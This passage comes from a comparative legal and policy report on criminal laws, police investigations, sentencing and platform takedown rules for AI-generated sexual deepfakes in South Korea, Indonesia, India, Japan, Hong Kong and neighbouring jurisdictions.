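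Police sometimes use whatever offences are available. After a video that put a film actor's face on another woman's body spread in November 2023, Delhi Police registered a case for identity theft, forgery and a breach of section 66E. Forgery seems a useful charge because the code punishes forging an electronic record to harm someone's reputation with up to three years in prison, even if the record is never published. But forgery under the code mostly concerns misrepresenting who made or authorised a record, as with a forged signature, and a fake nude normally does not misrepresent who produced it.

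Indian law protects children better than adults. Section 67B of the Information Technology Act covers anyone who creates, collects, browses, downloads or distributes digital images depicting children in an obscene, indecent or sexually explicit manner. Lawmakers long ago made it a crime to create or keep such images of children, in wording that also fits AI-generated images, but they have not done the same for images of adults.

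### Japan and Hong Kong

Japan's Penal Code has no specific offence for sexual deepfakes of adults. The country's 2014 revenge pornography law covers images that someone photographed or filmed, so it excludes AI-generated bodies. Police therefore use much older offences. Article 175 of the Penal Code punishes distributing or publicly displaying obscene material, including electronic records, with up to two years in prison, and Article 230 punishes defamation with up to three.

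In practice, Japanese police treat visible genitals as obscene, which is why commercial pornography in Japan blurs them. A fake with the same blurring may fall outside Article 175, although the woman is just as recognisable. Defamation requires the offender to have publicly alleged facts that damage someone's reputation, so an offender who captions the video as fake can argue that he alleged no such facts. Prosecuting defamation also requires a complaint from the victim, normally within six months of her learning who the offender is.

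In 2020 Tokyo police arrested two men over deepfake pornography of celebrities, on suspicion of defamation and of infringing the copyright in the underlying films. By 2025 police were also using Article 175, Japan's obscenity provision, which applies to generated images whether or not they depict a real person. In April of that year they arrested people for selling posters of naked women who did not exist, and in October they arrested a man who had allegedly sold access to AI images resembling well-known actresses and singers.

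Hong Kong has a consent-based offence for sharing intimate images, so it does not have to rely on obscenity law. Since October 2021, section 159AAE of its Crimes Ordinance has made it an offence to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition of an intimate image includes altered images. The offender must have intended to cause humiliation, alarm or distress, or have known of or been reckless about the risk of causing it.

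Hong Kong's intimate-image offence requires publication or a threat to publish, so it does not cover someone who only makes and keeps the images. In July 2025, women at the University of Hong Kong alleged that a law student had done this, generating more than 700 sexual images of some 20 to 30 women, including fellow students. They said a friend had found the images on his laptop. The university gave him a warning letter, and after public anger the city's Privacy Commissioner opened a criminal investigation. Prosecutors might once have tried the offence of obtaining access to a computer with dishonest intent, which they had used for many kinds of misconduct on phones and laptops, but in 2019 the Court of Final Appeal ruled that it does not cover a person's use of their own computer.

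### China and Malaysia

Article 363 of China's Criminal Law punishes producing or spreading obscene material for profit, with up to three years in prison in ordinary cases and up to life in the most serious. Prosecutors have applied it to the makers of a companion chatbot. Article 364 covers spreading such material without a profit motive and carries up to two years. Under a 2004 judicial interpretation, pictures posted online without a profit motive generally reach the criminal threshold at 400 items, or through other measures of scale such as the number of views. Below that threshold, police can detain the offender for up to fifteen days under public-order law. Because the threshold depends on how much material a person circulated, a man who posts three fakes of one classmate is likely to face only the administrative penalty, though he may do her more harm than someone who posts 400 pictures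 of strangers. The victim can bring a private prosecution for insult or defamation under Article 246, which allows up to three years.

Malaysia's Penal Code is based on the same colonial model as India's, and section 292 likewise covers making or possessing obscene material for sale or circulation. Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act also makes it an offence to send obscene or indecent content over a network, with a maximum of two years in prison since February 2025. In April 2025, police in Johor arrested a 16-year-old for allegedly selling manipulated nude pictures of girls at his school, and investigated under both provisions. The alleged sales made the case comparatively simple, because if he had kept the pictures to himself, the police would have had to show that he made them for circulation.

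### Indecency or missing consent

The objection to using obscenity law is that it misidentifies the harm. The court considers how explicit the image is and how it might affect the public, and treats the woman depicted as evidence of an offence against public morals rather than as its victim. A less explicit fake may therefore not be a crime, as the Indian and Japanese tests show. Remedies tend to reflect the same priorities. DPR RI points out that Indonesia's Pornography Law provides for the recovery of child victims but not of adult women, although protecting women is one of its stated aims.

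Victims can also be prosecuted for the same offences. Article 8 of the Pornography Law forbids anyone from deliberately or consensually becoming the object or model of pornography, and DPR RI warns that a person who recorded herself only for her own use can be treated as an offender. In 2010, Indonesian police named the people who appeared in leaked celebrity sex videos as suspects. In 2018, the Supreme Court sentenced Baiq Nuril Maknun, a school employee on Lombok, to six months under the ITE Law's decency clause. She had recorded her headteacher's sexual remarks on the telephone, and others had spread the recording. The president granted her an amnesty the following year.

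Someone whose face appears in a fake is at less legal risk than these defendants because she neither posed for the image nor recorded it, but police must first accept that it is fake. A woman in Indonesia who reports a convincing fake has reason to worry that she could be prosecuted if they don't, and that worry may keep her from reporting it.

Supporters of using existing law can reply that it is available now, without a parliament having to agree on a definition of deepfakes. A prosecutor also need not prove who is in the picture or that she refused, which would have mattered in the Goyang case. Police can act on their own initiative when a victim is ashamed, afraid or unaware of the images, whereas Indonesia's consent-based Article 14 normally requires the victim's complaint.

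This is a good argument for keeping an obscenity charge available. It is a weaker argument against having a consent-based offence, because lack of consent is seldom difficult to prove once police have found the victim. She can say that she never agreed, and few defendants could plausibly claim otherwise. Obscenity law has a real advantage only in cases without an identified victim, and in those it punishes the distribution of pornography, regardless of who appears in it.

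An obscenity law that punishes everyone who makes or keeps sexual pictures reaches couples who film themselves. Indonesia largely avoids this through its personal-use exemption, but the exemption also protects a man who keeps twelve fakes of a classmate on his laptop. His classmate did not agree to the pictures, but an offence without an element of consent does not distinguish him from the couple. DPR RI recommends respecting pornography that people make for themselves as a private matter and adding words such as "without the consent of the person" to the law, which together would solve the problem.

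### The student's twelve images in five countries

In the earlier example, a man made twelve fakes of an adult fellow student and posted three of them to a Telegram group. The table shows the penalties he could face for each act on a first conviction. The entries for India, Japan and Hong Kong give the law at the end of 2025.

| Country | Making the twelve images | Keeping the nine he did not post | Posting three to the group |
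|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Up to 7 years | Up to 3 years | Up to 7 years |
| Indonesia | Up to 10 years, but probably exempt if only for himself | Up to 4 years, but exempt if only for himself | Up to 10 years |
| India | No clear offence | No clear offence | Up to 3 years if obscene, or 5 if a sexual act is shown |
| Japan | No offence | No offence | Up to 2 years if obscene; up to 3 for defamation |
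| Hong Kong | No offence | No offence | Up to 5 years |

Making the images is straightforwardly criminal only in South Korea, where prosecutors need to show that she did not consent. In Indonesia they would have to address his reasons for making them. The three images he posted suggest that he did not make them only for himself, and a prosecutor could use them to cast doubt on his account of the other nine. An Indian prosecutor might try the same argument under section 294, if the Supreme Court's 2016 ruling still allows charges under that section. In Japan and Hong Kong his purpose would not matter, because making a fake of an adult is not an offence there.

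The laws differ most on the nine unposted images. South Korea would punish the student for having them, and would also punish a member of the group who saved the other three. A member who saved those three for himself would probably be exempt in Indonesia and would have committed no offence in the other three places. If the police seized the laptop before the student had posted anything, they would have a clear case in South Korea and very little to charge anywhere else.

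Posting the images could be a crime in all five jurisdictions, but the student's role as a witness would differ. In South Korea and Hong Kong, prosecutors must prove that she did not consent. The Hong Kong court would also consider whether he knew of or ignored the risk of distress, and a man who posts nude fakes of a classmate would find that hard to deny. In Indonesia, the three pictures are pornography regardless of her testimony. In India and Japan, the outcome could depend on what he chose to show in the images. If they show her naked but not in a sexual act, the five-year Indian offence probably does not apply. If the tool blurred the genitals, the Japanese obscenity charge may fail, and prosecutors would need her complaint to pursue him for defamation.

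## Identifying offenders and taking cases to judgment

A woman who finds a fake of herself on Telegram usually has a few screenshots and a username. No one can be prosecuted until the police connect that username to a person, which is often the hardest part of the case. South Korea publishes the most about how its police do this.

### Tracing an account

Whoever posted an image can delete the message or the whole channel in seconds. Since 1 July 2026, South Korean investigators have been able to ask platforms to preserve electronic data. The purpose is to stop suspects from destroying evidence on Telegram and social media (박, 2026, *텔레그램·SNS 삭제 증거 인멸 막는다…'사이버범죄 수사' 가속*). The platform keeps a copy while police apply for the warrant they need to see it.

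The police then need the phone number or internet address behind the account, which a South Korean telecom company can match to a customer. Usually only the platform has this information, and the platform is usually foreign. South Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received replies to about 15,466 (58%), according to figures that The Korea Times reported from the Seoul forum in August 2026. The share that helped must be lower, because a company can reply with a refusal or a number registered under a false name.

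Telegram first complied with a South Korean police request in September 2024, in a case described in The Asia Business Daily's *A Man in His 20s Created Fake Obscene Videos*. A group called Jagyeongdan had sexually exploited 234 people, 159 of them minors. Its leader approached men who were interested in "acquaintance humiliation" images, obtained their personal details and threatened to expose them. Police had been tracking the group since December 2023 but made little progress until Telegram supplied data nine months later. They arrested the alleged leader in January 2025. South Korean officers credit Telegram's cooperation to their pressure and persuasion, but Telegram also changed its policy worldwide in September 2024, weeks after French authorities arrested its founder.

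Undercover work depends less on the platform. With a superior's approval, officers can hide that they are police, but they need a court's permission to use a false identity. Until June 2025 these powers covered only cases with child victims. Since parliament extended them to adult victims, the number of operations has risen sharply, according to *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대* (장, 2026).

*Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) describes one such operation. In December 2025 a court allowed police in Busan to infiltrate a Telegram room where members were allegedly sharing sexual deepfakes. An investigator watched the room for several months and identified a suspected distributor, a serving traffic officer in Seoul. In August 2026 police seized his phone under a warrant that cited three images. Forensic analysis found about 5,600 images and videos, including some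 2,600 deepfakes and 1,600 items of CSAM. Police arrested him on 16 September, and he has reportedly confessed.

If police find evidence of an unrelated crime on a phone, they have to stop and apply for a new warrant, because South Korean courts can exclude evidence of crimes unrelated to the one in the original warrant. Between March 2022 and July 2026, the officer allegedly made more than 400 fakes of people he knew. For those made before the October 2024 amendment, prosecutors must still prove that he intended to distribute them.

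### Evidence held abroad

Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, has called for liaison offices, or "Korean desks", in the countries where the big platforms are based. He also wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty. The Council invited South Korea to join in 2023, but the country has not done so. According to 백 and 박, 81 countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, had ratified the treaty by November 2025. Members must be able to have data preserved quickly and can ask one another to preserve it. South Korea's new preservation system therefore removes one obstacle to joining.

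Membership would probably do more for requests to American companies than for the Telegram cases. Telegram operates from Dubai, and the United Arab Emirates had not joined by late 2025. The treaty also doesn't oblige a company to keep records it never collected. A newer United Nations convention, adopted by the General Assembly in December 2024, contains similar rules on preserving and obtaining electronic evidence. It could eventually reach more countries, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

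Another approach is to seize the proceeds. South Korean police reported in June 2026 that they had arrested two people who ran eight sites distributing sexual exploitation material and earned money from prostitution and gambling advertisements. Over six months, police seized or froze about 500 million won, roughly $360,000, in cybersex cases. Legal Daily's *韩国国会全体会议通过犯罪收益没收法案* (2026) reports that parliament has since allowed prosecutors to seek confiscation even when a suspect has died, fled abroad or disappeared. This should help against people who run sites from overseas, provided the money passes through somewhere a South Korean court order can reach.

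### What the police figures count

The fullest figures come from a crackdown between November 2024 and October 2025, described in Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). The table adds the number of deepfake suspects in custody, from Moon's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025), and figures for the first six months of the next crackdown, from 장.

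| Cases | Reported | Solved | Suspects | Held in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cybersex crimes, November 2024 to October 2025 | 4,413 | 3,411 | 3,557 | 221 |
| Deepfake crimes within that total | 1,827 | 1,462 | 1,438 | 72 |
| All cybersex crimes, November 2025 to May 2026 | – | 1,446 | 1,506 | 87 |

Police count a case as solved once they have identified a suspect and opened proceedings, whatever a court later decides. They held in custody only 5% of the 1,438 people whom the English-language press often describes as "arrested" for deepfake crimes.

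The press has often quoted a lower deepfake figure of 1,553, or 35.2% of reported cases, although The Korea Times described it as a share of detected cases. That figure covers only the false video offence under South Korea's Article 14-2 and related provisions. Police filed the other 274 deepfake cases, which involved synthetic images of minors, under the child protection law. The Korea Herald wrote that police counted such cases in both categories, but the four categories add up exactly to the total of 4,413, so each case probably appears only once.

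Nearly half the suspects for all cybersex crimes were teenagers. The share is 47.6% in the police breakdown, but the 1,761 teenagers in the Seoul forum's figures would be 49.5% of the 3,557 suspects. I'm not certain which is right, but the difference matters little.

Among deepfake suspects alone, about 62% were teenagers, down from about four in five in 2024, and another 30% were in their twenties. The new undercover operations may explain part of the fall, because they look for adult rooms on Telegram, whereas many of the 2024 cases came from schools.

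### Charges and sentences

A solved case does not always reach court, because prosecutors can suspend an indictment, declining to prosecute despite having enough evidence. The Seoul traffic officer had received a suspended indictment for a similar offence before he joined the police in April 2024.

Four recent judgments give some idea of what happens to those who are tried. The Asia Business Daily reported the Cheonan case, and 서울신문 reported two others in *학교 PC서 교사 사진 빼돌려 딥페이크 제작한 30대 징역 3년* (2026) and *대학원 연구실 동료들 얼굴로 딥페이크 성 착취물 1141개 만든 중국인 유학생* (2026). 김 (2026) reported the fourth in *교사 5명 얼굴로 불법 합성물 만든 10대 징역형 법정구속*.

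| Judgment | Conduct | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Cheonan, January 2025 | A student of 20 put the faces of three juniors from high school on nude bodies and distributed the images 11 times | 3 years, suspended for 5 |
| Busan, August 2026 | A school IT contractor copied photos and videos of staff at 19 schools and made deepfakes; he also kept CSAM | 3 years in prison |
| September 2026 | A graduate student made 1,141 deepfakes of seven colleagues from his laboratory | 18 months in prison |
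| Incheon, September 2026 | A teenager made and spread nude fakes of five teachers | Up to 2 years in prison |

The Cheonan and Busan defendants both received three-year sentences, but only the Busan defendant went to prison. The Cheonan court suspended its sentence for five years. South Korean judges can suspend sentences of up to three years, for no longer than five years, so both the sentence and the suspension were the maximum allowed. The court called the student's guilt heavy but took into account that some of the victims had settled with him. Settlements get victims compensation without a separate lawsuit, but they also favour defendants whose families can pay and put pressure on victims who would rather not deal with the offender.

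Newspapers choose striking cases, so these four cannot show how often offenders go to prison. The best available trend data cover a related offence, making CSAM. Since 2020 the number of defendants tried for it has risen almost tenfold while the share sent to prison has fallen, according to 이데일리's *N번방 후 성착취물 제작 재판 9배↑…법원 처벌은 ‘솜방망이’* (2026). The minimum sentence is five years, but judges often halve it, which makes it short enough to suspend.

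The numbers show that a high statutory minimum need not lead to prison. The newspaper's headline calls this a slap on the wrist, but the numbers alone do not prove that judges have become more lenient, because a tenfold increase in defendants has probably brought in many teenagers and less serious cases. The three-year minimum that parliament set in 2024 for distributing synthetic images for profit need not lead to prison either, because a judge can suspend that sentence without halving it first.

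### Teenage defendants

In South Korea, children aged 10 to 13 cannot receive a criminal penalty, but a juvenile court can order protective measures. These range from placement in a guardian's care, through probation, to up to two years in a juvenile institution. For offenders aged 14 to 18, prosecutors and judges can choose between protective measures and an ordinary criminal trial. Protective measures leave no criminal record.

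서울신문's *교사 5명 얼굴 나체사진에 합성하고 유포한 10대…법정 구속* (2026) reports that the court that tried the Incheon teenager considered his crime particularly bad because the posts revealed the teachers' real names, schools and contact details. The court gave him an indeterminate sentence, which has a shorter and a longer term and lets the authorities release a young prisoner after the shorter one if he behaves well.

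Some teenage suspects are clearly more than pranksters. Moon describes a 15-year-old who made and distributed 590 videos of female celebrities through three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. In another case, four teenagers told victims that fake videos of them were already circulating, and used this lie to make them produce real ones. A juvenile system needs to distinguish these offenders from a boy who made one picture of a classmate, and a single heavy maximum sentence doesn't help it do that.

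### Two cases in Semarang

In October 2025 a user on X posted deepfake pornographic videos with the faces of pupils and teachers from SMAN 11, a state high school in Semarang, Indonesia. The Star's *Students demand justice after deepfake porn scandal* reports that the victims themselves identified a former pupil, by then a law student, and went to his home, where they allegedly found the altered photos. He had taken the originals from their social media accounts and from a public online folder of school events. On 14 October he apologised in a video on the school's Instagram account and admitted editing and sharing the material. Fifteen pupils and alumni went to the police, and hundreds of pupils protested at the school.

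Unlike the South Korean police, the officers in Central Java hardly had to trace anyone, but they faced difficulties afterwards. They questioned at least ten witnesses and planned to consult experts in law, information technology, forensics and sociology. They also had to promise impartiality, because both of the suspect's parents were police officers in the city.

The choice of offence affected how quickly police could act. Police said that this was not a complaint offence, so they could investigate without waiting for a victim to complain, according to Indonesian headlines collected in OECD's *Indonesian Student Investigated for Creating and Distributing AI-Generated Deepfake Pornography*. This applies to the pornography and electronic information laws, but not to Indonesia's consent-based offence. The case had moved to formal investigation by 23 October, but the OECD's collection includes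 no verdict.

In the second case, police arrested and detained a university student who allegedly put his former girlfriend's face on pornographic images and videos and spread them on social media. The source, OECD's *Indonesian Student Arrested for AI-Generated Deepfake Pornography Targeting Ex-Girlfriend*, is a short machine-written summary that also gives no outcome. Two cases from one city are too few to measure a national system, but they suggest that Indonesian police will act on deepfakes under the existing laws. The convictions described earlier for real photographs are only indirect evidence that the charges would hold up in court.

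### Twenty-nine accounts in Karnataka

Indian police often start by pursuing accounts rather than people. On 22 May 2026, AI-generated images and clips that falsely showed the actress Rukmini Vasanth in a bikini beside a pool began to spread on social media. By 8 June, police in the state of Karnataka had registered a case against 29 accounts and written to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, according to The Star's *Indian actress Rukmini Vasanth deepfake case* (2026).

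After registering a case against an account, police still need the platform to tell them who controls it. Several of the 29 accounts may belong to one person or to people outside India. Prosecutors may also have to rely on identity offences, because a bikini picture is unlikely to be obscene under the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling and does not show a private area.

India's official crime statistics don't show how often deepfake cases end in conviction. They sort cybercrime by section of the law and by motive, and no section is specific to deepfakes, so convictions for synthetic images are counted together with those for real videos.

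### Whether heavier penalties deter

In June 2026, South Korean police announced that deepfake crimes had fallen from the same period a year earlier, though their statement gave no figure. They credited the tougher law and the crackdown, which they believe have taught people that offenders will be punished.

The timing of the reports makes this hard to accept as it stands. The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024) counts 812 reports up to 25 September 2024, 367 of them after the crackdown began on 28 August. The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* puts the daily rate after that date at about seven times the earlier rate. The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024) counts 964 reports up to 25 October. The table shows these totals as daily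 rates.

| Period | Reports a day |
|---|---|
| 1 January to 27 August 2024 | 1.9 |
| 28 August to 25 September 2024 | 12.7 |
| 26 September to 25 October 2024 | 5.1 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 4.3 to 5.0 |

The last row depends on whether the count includes synthetic images of minors. The heavier penalties took effect on 16 October 2024, so most of the fall from the peak came before anybody could be sentenced under them. Reports then stayed at more than twice the rate of early 2024 for a year under the new law. Neither the fall from September 2024 to 2025 nor the rise from the previous spring to 2025 is a fair measure of whether the law worked, because the peak included victims reporting old images after seeing the news.

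The later fall also has other possible explanations. The police comparison period began in November 2024, soon after the scandal, when victims and officers were unusually alert. 백 and 박 write that the issue then lost public attention during South Korea's martial law, impeachment and change of government. Offenders may also have moved to closed rooms or started generating images privately, so victims would not know to report them.

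Other counts have not fallen in the same way. *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) reports that the national support centre helped 3,052 victims of digital sex crimes aged 19 or younger in 2025, the first time that number had passed 3,000. That total includes victims of real footage as well as fakes, and may partly reflect better awareness of the centre. The regulator's count of deepfake items has also risen, mostly because of the backlog described earlier.

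The law may well have deterred some people, particularly casual viewers who learned that watching had become a crime, but the police figures cannot show whether it did. Repeating the education ministry's 2024 survey of pupils would be a better test because the survey does not depend on anyone going to the police.

Research on deterrence has generally found that the likelihood of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence. In the crackdown year, South Korean police solved 77.3% of reported cybersex cases, up from 69.5%. If offenders notice the increase, it may deter them more than raising the maximum sentence from five years to seven. Pupils in the ministry's survey seem to agree, as 79.8% chose quick and certain punishment as a way to prevent these crimes, second only to prevention education and greater awareness at 85.5%.

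### The case for education

Cho told the Seoul forum that many young suspects had treated the images as entertainment to share with friends and said they had not realised it was a serious offence. If they really did not know, schools could prevent some cases by explaining the law. But suspects have an obvious reason to plead ignorance, and 백 and 박 conclude from the ministry's survey that teenagers already know digital sex crimes are wrong and harmful, and that some commit them anyway.

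백 and 박 want schools to address pupils as bystanders rather than as potential victims or offenders. This suits the crime because it often needs an audience. A boy who posts a fake of a classmate in a group chat is looking for a reaction, and his friends can report him or refuse to react. Lessons would focus on what victims face afterwards, such as gossip, blame from relatives and repeated messages from acquaintances asking if they are the person in the video.

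백 and 박 suggest that someone who finds a fake should consult a support organisation or report it to the police or regulator instead of telling the person in it, because such messages distress victims. This part of their advice is debatable. It may spare the victim some pain, but she then cannot preserve evidence, warn her family or decide for herself whether to complain. Prosecutors will also need her eventually, since a consent-based offence requires a real victim. Having a trained counsellor tell her privately would probably be better than silence or a message from a colleague.

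The evidence for education is no stronger than the evidence for heavier sentences, as it rests mostly on reasoning about why teenagers offend. But education also reaches children under 14, who cannot face criminal penalties. Police already work with the education ministry on prevention materials, and school police officers give classes on cyber sexual violence. Juvenile courts can also combine the two approaches by ordering probation and a course for first offenders and reserving prison for those who run channels with hundreds of members.

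## Getting an image removed from a platform

Criminal cases take months or years, and a woman who finds a fake of herself online usually wants it gone the same day. She can ask for removal before anyone knows who posted it. Depending on the country, she can go to the platform, a regulator or ministry, a court, or a state-funded support centre that pursues deletion for her.

The platform's own report form is the most direct route because the complaint goes straight to the company. The large social networks ban non-consensual sexual images in their rules, so the victim doesn't need to cite a law. But the company decides whether to remove the image, and in many countries it faces no consequence for leaving it up. A regulator or ministry can turn her complaint into a removal order after its staff check it. A court can also order removal if she can pay a lawyer. A support centre searches for copies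 and files the requests, so she doesn't have to look at the images again, but it usually can't force a foreign site to cooperate.

Before requesting removal by any of these routes, a victim should save the web address, the username, the date and a screenshot, because removal can destroy the police's only lead. Indian platforms must keep removed material and related records for 180 days so that investigators can ask for them.

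### India's two-hour and three-hour limits

India sets the shortest deadlines of the three main countries in its Information Technology Rules of 2021 (the IT Rules), which list what an intermediary must do to keep its safe harbour. India's IT ministry amended the rules on 10 February 2026 and gave platforms ten days to comply. Bar and Bench (2026) reported that the amendment cut the deadline for obeying an official direction from 36 hours to three, and for "specified content removal complaints" from 24 hours to two.

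The two-hour limit in rule 3(2)(b) applies when an individual, or someone acting for her, complains about material that on its face exposes her private area, shows her fully or partly naked or in a sexual act, or impersonates her. The rule expressly includes "artificially morphed images", so it covers fake nudes. The limit starts when the platform receives her complaint. The three-hour limit in rule 3(1)(d) starts when the platform receives a court order or a written notice from an authorised official. She would need such an order if the platform had ignored her complaint.

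The amendment gives platforms 36 hours for other urgent complaints and seven days for ordinary grievances. A victim who reports harassment but doesn't mention that the image is sexual could wait days for the platform to remove an image it should have removed within two hours.

The two-hour limit also doesn't depend on how convincing the fake is. Since February the IT Rules have defined "synthetically generated information" as content that looks real and that people would probably mistake for a real person or event. Many of the images in South Korean judgments were clumsy composites that might not meet this definition, but they would still be morphed images under the older wording of rule 3(2)(b).

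The objections to such a short limit are mostly practical. According to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026), rule 3 applies to intermediaries in general. A small forum with one volunteer administrator cannot answer complaints around the clock. Two hours also leaves little time to check that the person complaining is the person in the picture. Someone who sells sexual pictures of herself could have them taken down by a former partner's false complaint. The platform has little reason to resist, since the amended rules confirm that removing synthetic content to comply with them does not endanger its safe harbour. That bias toward removal seems acceptable for fake nudes, because a wrongly deleted picture can be restored while a wrongly retained one may spread beyond recovery, but it is harder to defend for political content.

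A platform that misses the deadline loses the protection of section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which shields intermediaries from liability for what users post, but it faces no automatic fine. Someone must still sue or prosecute it, and a court must find that it broke another law, such as the ban on transmitting sexually explicit material. Under the amendment, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), a platform with more than five million registered users in India fails its duties if it knowingly permits unlawful synthetic content or fails to act against it. A victim can use a dated copy of her complaint to show that the platform knew.

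She can also appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed panel that aims to decide within 30 days, which is much longer than the two-hour deadline. Asking the police or a ministry for an official notice would probably be faster, if an authorised officer is willing to sign one.

### Indonesia's notices, warnings and fines

In Indonesia, the ministry Komdigi has the main role in removals. Under a 2020 ministerial regulation, both the public and government bodies can request removal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. A platform must remove content within 24 hours of receiving an order, or within four hours in urgent cases, which are terrorism, child pornography, and content that causes public unrest. The 24-hour limit presumably applies to a fake nude of an adult, unless officials decide that it disturbs the public. *Komdigi Will Take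 Strict Action On Digital Platforms That Spread Pornographic Content*, a report by the Indonesian news site VOI, likewise mentions the four-hour limit only for child pornography and terrorism.

Indonesia's four-hour takedown rule, Ministerial Decree 127, does not shorten the time for removing sexual images. It concerns disinformation and hate speech (Prayoga, 2026, *Komdigi Terbitkan SK Takedown Ujaran Kebencian dalam 4 Jam*). The minister signed it on 13 March 2026, and Indonesians heard a great deal about it that autumn, so a victim could easily think it applied to her.

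Komdigi sends its orders through SAMAN, a system introduced by a 2024 decree on content moderation. According to the law firm Makarim & Taira S.'s *Update on Fines and Content Takedowns for Online Platforms in Indonesia* (2025), SAMAN covered pornography from the start of its pilot phase on 28 October 2024 and has covered all prohibited content since 28 October 2025. Platforms can connect their own systems to SAMAN and receive orders automatically. If SAMAN breaks down, their deadlines pause.

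*Kepmen Kominfo No. 522* (Malichatoen, 2025), a critical paper for the Alliance of Independent Journalists, quotes the 2024 decree as requiring the ministry to verify a report, notify the platform, seek clarification and document the case before ordering removal. In *Aturan Takedown Konten 4 Jam Lewat Kepmen, Komdigi Buka Suara* (Hutasoit, 2026), an official says that after verifying a report, Komdigi sends the platform a notice and gives it 12 hours to respond if the content is urgent and 24 if it is not, and can then order removal. The official was explaining the decree on disinformation and hate speech, so the same periods are likely but not certain to apply to pornography.

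If they do, a platform can take up to 48 hours to remove a fake nude of an adult after the ministry has verified the report: 24 hours to answer the notice and 24 to obey the order. It would have only 28 hours to remove a non-urgent post that the ministry classes as hate speech. The longer limit for fake nudes is hard to justify. A notice period makes sense when a platform may reasonably argue that a post is lawful, but few platforms would defend a fake nude that already breaks their own rules. Komdigi is now preparing to add a public notice before it cuts off access, according to *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026). This step responds to criticism over political posts and should not apply to sexual images of real people.

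Indonesia fines platforms that do not comply. The formula, which Malichatoen quotes, multiplies a maximum number of points by six indices, which reflect the type of content, the platform's number of active users, its annual sales, how many warnings it has had, its record of dealing with flagged content, and how viral the post is. A low value for any index therefore reduces the whole fine. This is a problem for intimate images because the virality index depends on how many people had viewed or downloaded the content when the ministry requested removal. A fake shared in a group of 40 classmates would have a low index, even though those classmates may be most of the people the victim sees every week.

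In one case, Komdigi found pornographic content on X on 12 September 2025 and sent a second warning, with a fine, on 20 September. X removed the content two days later, according to VOI's *Komdigi Sends Third Warning Letter To X For Not Paying Administrative Fines* (2025). By 8 October it had neither paid nor formally replied, so the ministry sent a third letter. X had no office or liaison official in Indonesia at the time, although the regulations require one. Removal came ten days after the ministry found the content, in a category that officials had chosen for early enforcement. One case is limited evidence, and this one did not necessarily involve a fake, but the timing suggests that the fine prompted the removal.

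Indonesia's Sexual Violence Crimes Law of 2022 also gives victims of electronic sexual violence a right to have sexual content deleted. This right may not cover fakes, because it is unsettled whether a generated image counts as a "recording" under that law. A complaint to Komdigi avoids the question because the ministry needs to find only that the image is pornographic.

The person who posted an image can object only after it is removed, and the ministry that ordered the removal decides the objection. *Tata Kelola Moderasi Konten yang Akuntabel dan Demokratis di Indonesia* (2025), a paper by the media-monitoring group Remotivi, criticises this as a denial of due process. Removing fake nudes first is right, since waiting for a decision on the objection would keep them online, but an independent body could make that decision just as easily.

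### South Korea's Commission and support centre

South Korea's Telecommunications Business Act requires large platforms to delete illegal sexual footage, including false videos, "without delay" once a victim or a designated organisation reports it. The law sets no deadline in hours. The duty covers only material that is open to the public, which is a serious limitation because offenders often use closed chat rooms.

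A victim can also complain to the Standards Commission. Its digital sex crimes subcommittee reviews the item and can request that the platform delete it. The Commission has allowed electronic reviews since 2020, which are much faster than in-person meetings, and aims to decide within 24 hours. If a foreign site ignores the request, the Commission asks domestic internet providers to block it. Commission official Kim Byung-joon told the Seoul forum that such sites rarely comply and that there was "no practical way to compel them", The Korea Times reported. Even a blocked image can remain reachable in South Korea through content delivery networks, which keep copies of a site on servers in many places.

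Blocking also works better for websites than for messaging apps. An internet provider can stop customers from reaching a site's address, but messages inside an app are encrypted in transit, so South Korea couldn't have providers block a single Telegram group without blocking all of Telegram.

The 24-hour target also depends on the Commission having members to make decisions. A woman who complained in October 2025, during the gap between the old subcommittee and the new one, would have waited about half a year for a formal decision on her image, although staff could still ask a platform to remove it voluntarily. Such a gap would not affect an Indian platform's two-hour duty, because the duty begins without any official having to act.

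Most other countries lack a support centre like South Korea's, which the government opened in 2018 within the Women's Human Rights Institute of Korea. A victim, a close relative or someone the victim authorises gives the staff the image or its web address. The staff search for other copies, send deletion requests to each platform or site, check whether the material is gone and repeat the search later. The service is free, and the state can recover the cost from the offender.

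The centre sent about 170,000 deletion requests in 2021, 214,000 in 2022, 245,000 in 2023 and 300,000 in 2024. In 2024 it helped a little over 10,000 people, sending roughly 30 requests for each. These totals cover real footage as well as fakes, several requests may concern the same picture, and some will have failed, so they are better evidence of the work that deletion takes than of how many images were removed. Very few victims could send 30 requests to companies in several countries and check the results while also dealing with the police, university and family.

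The centre struggles to get images removed from illegal sites, which were the subject of just over half of its requests in 2025. These sites earn money from the material, so a polite request from a public institution gives them no reason to take it down.

### Four other countries

The table gives the law in four other countries as enacted by the end of 2025, for sexual images of adults.

| Country | Where a victim can go | How quickly the platform must act | What happens if it does not |
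|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The platform or the communications regulator | The Online Safety Act gives priority to CSAM and financial fraud, which leaves out adult images | Penalties of up to 10 million ringgit |
| Singapore | A new Online Safety Commission, or a court | By the time the Commission sets in its direction | Prosecution and access blocking |
| Taiwan | A government centre for sexual images, or the police | It must restrict or remove the image once authorities notify it | Fines of up to NT$600,000, which authorities can repeat |
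| Brazil | The platform, without a court order | "Diligently" after the victim's notice | The platform shares civil liability for the harm |

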